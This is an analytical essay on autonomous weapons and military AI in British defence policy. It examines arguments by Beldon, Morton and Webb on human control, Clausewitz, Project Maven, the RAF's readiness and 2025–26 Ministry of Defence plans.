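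Beldon argues that states will want autonomous weapons whatever the law says. He cites Ray Mabus, then US Navy Secretary, who called for "an autonomous strike fighter" able to operate in contested environments. He also cites nuclear weapons, which seem incompatible with humanitarian law but remain in several arsenals and have arguably helped to keep the peace. The analogy is poor because nuclear weapons can deter without being used, while states would build autonomous weapons to use them. A state willing to ignore a ban might also ignore Beldon's humanitarian code. He could answer that a state would sacrifice less by following a code than by giving up the weapon, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether the software followed the code.

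The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, argues that delegating violence to a machine violates human dignity, however well the machine performs. Beldon answers that this treats human mistakes as more acceptable than a machine's correct decisions, and a civilian whom the machine would have spared has good reason to agree with him.

If the kind of machine Beldon describes existed, his case for using it would be fairly strong. That would not mean states should reject a ban now, because the weapons they can build until then may fall well short of his description.

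Wing Commander Guy Edwards argued in 2013 that none of the arguments against highly automated weapons is truly compelling, and that the weapons would bring many advantages at acceptable risk. He was partly concerned that a country that fails to engage with the subject could suffer severe military disadvantage and weaken its robotics industry. That is a good reason to do research, but a rival's progress does not make a weapon ethical. The Mitchell Institute (2024), an American centre for air power studies, published an argument closer to Beldon's, that well-designed autonomous weapons would make the use of force more ethical and that a ban would be counterproductive.

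### Human control when the link fails

Requiring meaningful human control is a position between a ban and Beldon's machine. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, argues that autonomous weapons do not inherently break the laws of war, but differ so fundamentally from earlier weapons that states should add this requirement. It would keep someone answerable for each attack.

The weakness of requiring human approval is that a person can approve an attack without really deciding on it. Beldon reports the argument that the information automated systems present pushes operators towards a particular action. Tucker-Lowe saw a similar problem in having one person supervise several aircraft. Automation gives the supervisor more time for decisions but less understanding of what is going on.

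The standard is hardest to apply when an operator approves a target, the aircraft loses its link, and someone then walks into the scene. The approval was genuine, but the operator gave it before that person appeared. In Lee's 2013 case, the crew called off a strike because of a possible bystander. With the link down, the aircraft has to make that judgement itself or ignore the change. If it ignores the change and fires, the operator's approval was much like laying a mine. Tucker-Lowe's distinction also favours holding fire, since being permitted to attack does not mean one should.

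Beldon's ideal machine would weigh the newcomer against its commander's intent, and might still attack. Beldon concedes that even this machine would need clear orders, and cites the Light Brigade's disastrous charge at Balaclava, which followed an ambiguous order. If the link is lost, the machine cannot ask what an order meant. Beldon also wrote that the most advanced machines of 2015 could behave unpredictably when something unexpected happened, which is a good reason not to let them fire in this case.

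Holding fire can also lead to deaths. Lee imagines a Taliban commander and several bomb-makers who will launch waves of attacks unless the crew strikes at once. In Lee's reading, Walzer could accept the strike even if a bystander died, while McMahan could not. But in the line Lee quotes, McMahan forbids "intentional attacks" on civilians, and the crew would foresee this death without intending it. If an aircraft always held fire when it had no link, an enemy could also protect a commander by jamming the link.

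In *An Ethics Framework for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lee sorts the issues into four groups: the ethics of war as a whole, human responsibility, weapons and ways of fighting, and the assessment and reduction of risk. The last is especially useful here because planners know that communications links fail, so they can decide before take-off how long an approval lasts, what changes cancel it and who answers for the result.

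They could also let the aircraft cancel an attack by itself but never choose a new target. Noticing that someone has come into view is much easier than judging whether that person is a civilian. Such an aircraft could do what Lee's Reaper crew did, and would provide some of the humanitarian benefit Beldon wants while people still made the choice to kill. It would fail to notice some bystanders, and would sometimes spare a target whose death would have saved others.

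### What Britain has promised

Britain's promises about autonomous weapons have depended heavily on how it defined them. In 2011 the Ministry of Defence described an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", which could then choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. The International Committee of the Red Cross used a much broader working definition in 2014, covering any weapon that can independently select and attack targets. An aircraft that searched an area and attacked every tank it recognised would be autonomous under the Red Cross definition but only automated under the Ministry's, because it would not understand anybody's intent. The Ministry's concept note *Human Machine Teaming* (2018) acknowledges that people often confuse the two terms, reading the "A" in RAS (remote and automated systems) as "autonomous".

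The narrow definition made it easier for ministers to make firm promises. In 2013 a Foreign Office minister told Amnesty International that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and "currently has no intention of developing them". In October 2015 Penny Mordaunt, then the armed forces minister, told the House of Commons that trained people control British drones at all times.

The Foreign Office, with the Ministry's support, represents Britain at the United Nations talks on these weapons in Geneva. According to Beldon, the British position in 2015 was that existing humanitarian law effectively banned them. States must check whether a new weapon would be lawful, and Britain held that a fully autonomous one could never meet the principles of humanity, proportionality and distinction. Beldon found this better defined than American policy, which called for "appropriate levels of human judgment"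 without defining "appropriate". However, he doubted that the British position would last.

In *Lethal and autonomous*, written for the campaign group Drone Wars UK, Peter Burt (2019) argued that Britain was developing the components of autonomous weapons despite its assurances. His claim and the assurances could both be true, since a weapon can choose its own targets and still not meet the 2011 definition. A House of Lords committee wanted a stricter limit and, according to Defence in Depth, warned that the autonomous power to hurt people "should never be vested in artificial intelligence".

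Beldon was responding to the 2011 definition and the promises of 2013 and 2015, which are not the current rules. The Ministry published a policy on responsible AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, in 2022. In 2024, Webb reported that the standard was a human on the loop with meaningful control. This is a more useful test than whether a machine understands intent, because it concerns what people can do. But a supervisor who has lost the link to the aircraft cannot step in, so the test must specify whether limits that people set before take-off count as control.

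Morton accuses Britain of sending mixed messages by opposing a ban on autonomous weapons while saying it does not intend to build them. A country that will never want a weapon seems to lose nothing by banning it. The Ministry could reply that existing law already forbids the weapons it has renounced, and that a new treaty might define autonomy broadly enough to include Phalanx, which stops missiles too fast for a person to counter. That defence is reasonable, but it doesn't settle which weapons Britain would accept between Phalanx and a machine that understands its orders. The RAF now wants aircraft that fall somewhere in that range and would recognise targets automatically and keep working without a communications link.

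## AI, the nature of war and the RAF's readiness

If aircraft can recognise targets and keep working without a communications link, people may still decide whether to go to war but have less say in how it unfolds. In 2023 Wing Commander Alison Morton asked in the Review whether AI would change the nature of war. She starts from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War* in the early nineteenth century. He held that war's character changes with technology, law and society, but its nature stays the same. He described that nature as a trinity of violence, chance and reason, which Morton links to the people, the armed forces and the government.

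Her argument runs as follows:

1. War's nature consists of violence, chance and political reason.
2. All three depend on people.
3. People will go on directing war, programming the machines and sending them to fight.
4. AI will therefore change the character of war and leave its nature alone.

She expects AI to put some pressure on each part of the trinity. Governments that fight with machines may lose touch with their own people. The defence scholar Frank Hoffman, whose work she draws on, expects more "cabinet wars", which leaders would start because they seem to carry little political risk. AI may reduce the role of chance by making battles more predictable, but she doubts it will remove the accidents and delays that Clausewitz called friction. Commanders would still need an instinct that takes decades of experience to build.

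Chance seems to depend on people less than Morton supposes. Her own examples of what holds armies back include engines that run out of oil and uncertainty about what lies in the next valley, and two armies of machines would face both problems. This helps her conclusion, since chance would survive even without soldiers. But her argument still rests on the claim that people will go on directing war, because political reason would not survive without them.

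Morton herself gives reasons to question that claim. She reports warnings about "hyperwar", in which machines decide almost instantly, policy lags behind and political direction may disappear. She replies that politicians are "unlikely to cede control to a machine", but offers no evidence for this forecast. She later gives a reason to doubt it when she notes that Britain would be at a disadvantage if its machines always had to wait for a person to act and an enemy's did not. A government under attack could loosen its rules a little at a time without ever deciding to give up control.

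"Directing war" can mean deciding whether to fight, for what purpose and when to stop. Morton's case is strong for these decisions, because a cabinet has time to discuss them. It can also mean controlling the fighting once it starts, which is harder at machine speed. The second affects the first, because if automated forces respond to a false alarm and the fighting spreads within minutes, ministers will have to direct a war they did not choose.

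The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) predicts that new technologies will "compress decision times dramatically" and often require responses at machine speed. It also promises that people will keep political control of Britain's nuclear weapons at all times, however the country uses AI in its strategic systems. That promise secures Morton's third step for nuclear weapons, where failure would be worst, but it does not cover conventional weapons.

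### Project Maven after Google

Morton uses Project Maven to argue that ethical concerns in democracies can "thwart military progress". Maven was a Pentagon programme to help analysts pick out military targets in video. Google gave up its contract in June 2018, after thousands of employees signed a petition against the work. Morton then describes what Maven would have done "if progressed", as though it had ended when Google left.

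The Pentagon continued the Maven programme without Google. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that a Maven system from the software company Palantir helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the American and Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026. The protest therefore removed one supplier and may have delayed the programme, but Morton gives no evidence of how long any delay was.

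The later history of Maven is more relevant to her argument about political control. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many people can work on targets at once, so each decision may have taken longer, but political leaders could not have examined every strike. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek reports that US officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. People chose this war and, according to one AI supplier's chief executive, made the final decision on targets. It is still disputed whether they had enough time and information to exercise real judgement.

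### Does better technology win wars?

Morton doubts that AI will give any state lasting dominance. She cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that the technologically superior side won eight of 16 wars between 1956 and 1992, so technology predicted victory about as well as chance.

Biddle's count of 16 wars is good evidence against the idea that the side with better technology nearly always wins, but the sample is too small to distinguish no advantage from a moderate one. If the side with better technology had a two-in-three chance of winning each war, it would still win eight or fewer of 16 about one time in eight.

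The wars are also not a random sample. A government that expects to lose badly to better weapons may concede without fighting, and its defeat is then not counted. Strong states also fight distant wars over limited stakes and withdraw when casualties and spending rise. Morton mentions Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya as recent British campaigns in which superior technology did not bring success. In such wars the technology may have worked well in battle but been unsuited to the political aim.

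She concludes that a technological advantage is necessary for strategic success but not sufficient. Her best historical case contradicts the claim that it is necessary. She writes that in 1940 Germany had about as many tanks as Britain and France and won through better organisation. Its panzer divisions combined tanks with infantry, engineers and air support, whereas Allied armoured divisions consisted almost entirely of tanks. German commanders also learned to prefer a fair decision within minutes to a perfect one that came too late.

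The example supports a narrower and more useful claim, that armed forces gain most from a new technology when they reorganise around it. Morton doubts that they do this readily. She repeats the historian Eliot Cohen's comparison of the US Army with General Motors. The two had broadly similar organisation charts in 1950, but General Motors later cut much of its middle management, while an army corps kept much the same structure.

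### The strategy Morton asked for

Morton's main recommendation was out of date when the Review printed it. She writes that Britain must develop an AI strategy specifically for defence, but the Ministry had published one on 15 June 2022, which she does not acknowledge. She also writes that no such strategy exists "in 2020" and calls the Integrated Review, which the government published in 2021, "forthcoming". Morton completed a fellowship at the University of Exeter in 2020, so she probably wrote the article then.

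Neither the author nor the editors added a note to explain this. The article's account of British policy, foreign spending and the AI industry dates from 2020. Its argument about Clausewitz has aged better because it depends little on current facts. The delay also lets readers compare what Morton wanted with what the Ministry had already promised.

| Morton's recommendation | The 2022 strategy |
|---|---|
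| Train and keep people with AI skills | A skills framework and new AI career paths |
| Buy technology faster, including from small firms | Quicker acquisition and more opportunities for small and medium-sized firms |
| Build the capacity to test AI systems for safety | A centre to assess weaknesses in AI systems and threats to them |
| Cooperate with NATO allies | Joint work with allies, including on development and testing |
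| Provide strong leadership and accountability | "No single overall owner for AI in Defence" |

The clearest difference is in who is in charge. The Ministry of Defence divided responsibility among its head office, its business units and Strategic Command. This is reasonable because software for supplies and software for weapons need different experts, but it makes it harder to tell who is at fault if progress is slow.

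Four years later, the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter to staff from the Defence Secretary and defence chiefs, called for "an urgent and decisive step change" and promised a new strategic approach. The Ministry had written a strategy but had evidently struggled to make the organisational changes that Morton wanted.

### Webb on data and human control

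Squadron Leader Andy Webb argues in a 2024 viewpoint that the RAF knows why it must adapt but not yet how. At the time, Webb was studying for a doctorate on AI and the design of organisations.

The first weak point is data. The armed forces keep it in separate systems and inconsistent formats, often under security classifications that limit who can see it. Webb compares data to an aircraft's charts, its fuel and its crew's knowledge all at once. Cyber specialists cannot fix these problems alone, because the engineers, intelligence staff and others who collect and use the data are the ones who know what it means. Webb asks how many of them have the statistical training to know what to record and how to keep it reliable.

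Webb also expects the right amount of human control to vary. Machines can quickly make frequent decisions with minor consequences, while people keep the rare, serious ones. If an enemy starts to decide faster, machines take over some decisions that people would otherwise have made. The RAF should work out in advance how this would happen, since there will be no time under attack.

This is more realistic than a fixed rule, but it weakens Morton's assurance that people will stay in charge, because the enemy's speed partly determines how much control they keep. Webb says that policy reserves some decisions for people but gives no test for which decisions should never pass to machines. The lack of a test matters most in a war with a capable opponent, when the pressure to act quickly is greatest and a mistake would do the most harm.

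Speed is useful only if the rest of the organisation can keep up. Webb's example is a "lightning-fast supply allocation tool" that has to wait for people to move the goods or for an operational headquarters to set priorities. Suppose delivering a spare engine takes ten hours: one to choose the depot, six for headquarters to decide which squadron comes first and three for transport. If software chose the depot in a second, delivery would still take about nine hours.

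The obvious next step is to speed up the headquarters too, but when it gives one squadron the engine, another goes without, and that can affect a whole operation. A harmless tool at the bottom of the organisation can create pressure to automate more serious decisions further up. Planning software can create the same pressure. The Ministry of Defence reports that in a 2021 army exercise, machine-learning software greatly reduced planning time and produced results at least as good as the human team's. Commanders benefit from this only if they can also judge and carry out the plans faster.

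### Can people know too much about an AI?

Webb cites a 2022 study by DeStefano and colleagues, which found that people who knew more about how an AI worked were less likely to accept its decisions, because they were overconfident in their own judgement. This could lead to worse results. Webb calls this the "transparency paradox", and it complicates the case for teaching people how AI works so that they can judge its advice.

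Rejecting a machine's advice is a mistake only when the advice is good, and a changing enemy can make software less reliable just when people have learned to trust it. Air force staff can also accept bad advice too readily. Webb notes that secrecy and separate branches make them more likely to accept "on faith" what another part of the organisation tells them.

An operator most needs to know when the system tends to be wrong, so a record of its errors in similar conditions would help more than an explanation of how its network calculates an answer. Webb partly addresses this by recommending "systems thinking", which means studying how people and software behave together instead of separately. Webb also suggests that staff will trust a system more readily if respected colleagues have helped to develop and test it.

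The viewpoint proposes teaching everyone in the RAF systems thinking and data literacy as part of their general education, starting in basic training and returning to both subjects as people advance. Specialists would later learn to classify uses of AI by their ethical risk and the human control they need. According to Webb, general military education did not cover AI concepts at the time. The proposals are sensible, although Webb has no evidence yet that such courses lead to better decisions.

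Webb's forecast about jobs is less well supported. Research comparing patents with job descriptions suggests that AI will replace highly skilled work in particular, whereas robots mostly replaced low-skilled work. Webb infers that the RAF may need a smaller proportion of senior officers and experienced specialists. Webb cites a Royal Navy programme that cut senior posts by up to 30%, but does not show that AI contributed to the cuts. Experienced specialists are also most likely to notice when an AI is wrong, so cutting their numbers might make its errors harder to catch.

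Several of Webb's ideas have since become official plans. In the June 2026 letter, the Ministry of Defence encourages all personnel to take existing AI training within a year. It also promises to revise professional military education and connect its main databases, which implies that the data were still scattered. The Ministry wants staff to "move away from scepticism" and use AI every day, but it does not mention how hard it is to know when scepticism is right.

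Individual staff now face that difficulty. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026), which draws on a freedom of information request, reports that the Ministry leaves staff to verify AI-generated information themselves and does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents. The quality of the checking will therefore depend on what each person knows, which is a strong practical argument for Webb's training.

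### How the forecasts have fared

In 2019 Waller and Morgan thought general AI was at least decades away. They based this on an expert survey published in 2011, six years before the chess program they treated as a breakthrough. In 2024 Webb saw "scant evidence" that superintelligence would arrive "during our lifetime".

AI has since advanced much faster than either essay led readers to expect. In December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by the LessWrong writer djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. AI's abilities are also broader. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes when controlling a simulated robot.

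AI's abilities still have important gaps. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reported that two leading models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Forecasters disagree about how soon such gaps will close. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI will be better than any human expert before 2029.

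If Erdil's median of 2040 is right, Waller and Morgan's "decades" may just about hold, since they wrote 21 years before that date. Webb's statement looks weaker, because there is now considerable evidence that machines could surpass the best human minds within the lifetime of most serving officers, though nobody can give a reliable date.

The error has little effect on Waller and Morgan's framework, which looked only about ten years ahead. It affects Webb's argument more. Webb set aside general AI and superintelligence because they had no credible timeline, and therefore told readers to judge Morton's military revolution one narrow system at a time. Morton's own assumption also becomes harder to defend, because a minister who can easily overrule a machine that is good at one task will find it harder to overrule one that has usually given better advice than the generals.

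### What the leadership has said

Three outside reviewers led the Ministry of Defence's 2025 review of defence. *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* treats AI as part of a new way of fighting, in which networks of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous equipment would share data, with "military systems making decisions at machine-speed". The government accepted all 62 recommendations. It promised the RAF autonomous fighters and committed more than £1 billion to integrating the armed forces through a "Digital Targeting Web", due in 2027.

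In the introduction, Sir Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, wrote that "the very nature of warfare is being transformed" in Ukraine. Morton would call this a change of character. The outside reviewers were closer to her terms when they described the greatest change in how war is fought for more than a century. Starmer was probably not taking a position on Clausewitz, but his phrase shows how easily people outside staff colleges overlook the distinction between war's nature and its character.

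*The Strategic Defence Review and the Challenge of Turning Ambition into Action*, from the defence research institute RUSI, points out that the defence review does not describe the mix of forces the RAF should have as it uses more uncrewed systems. In 2013 Britain had at least a rough proportion in mind for that mix.

Air Chief Marshal Sir Harv Smyth, the head of the RAF, had a chance to fill that gap in a lecture at King's College London on 25 November 2025, which the RAF printed in the Review's Winter 2025 issue. A chart lists his priorities under four headings: people, readiness for war, NATO and capability. "AI, Autonomy, Digital" is the last entry under capability and one of sixteen in the chart.

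In the lecture itself, Smyth welcomes the purchase of F-35A jets that would return the RAF to a nuclear role, up to £1 billion for air and missile defence at home, and a more ambitious approach to space. He says nothing about AI, autonomy or uncrewed aircraft in the rest of the speech, even when he discusses control of the air. He speaks about recruiting, training and keeping people, but not about the data skills that Webb considered urgent.

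One speech is limited evidence of an air force's priorities. Smyth said he was picking out areas of "renewed focus and opportunity", and the RAF already had a separate strategy for uncrewed aircraft. Still, he was addressing academics, industry and politicians 88 days into the job, and he chose not to discuss AI.

The signatories of the June 2026 letter included Smyth's superior, the Chief of the Defence Staff, Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, who commands the heads of all the services under the 2025 reforms. The letter announced a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce to work on intelligence, electronic warfare, planning and swarms of uncrewed systems, and said that every major exercise would include AI.

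By October Britain had a new government, which Cole and Wilkinson (2026) say in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* had "doubled down on its ambitions for AI". In *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) warns that secrecy, dependence on private contractors and weak safeguards put human control at risk. In June the Ministry of Defence had promised to develop its legal and ethical framework for AI, as the last of eleven actions under the heading "People and Culture".
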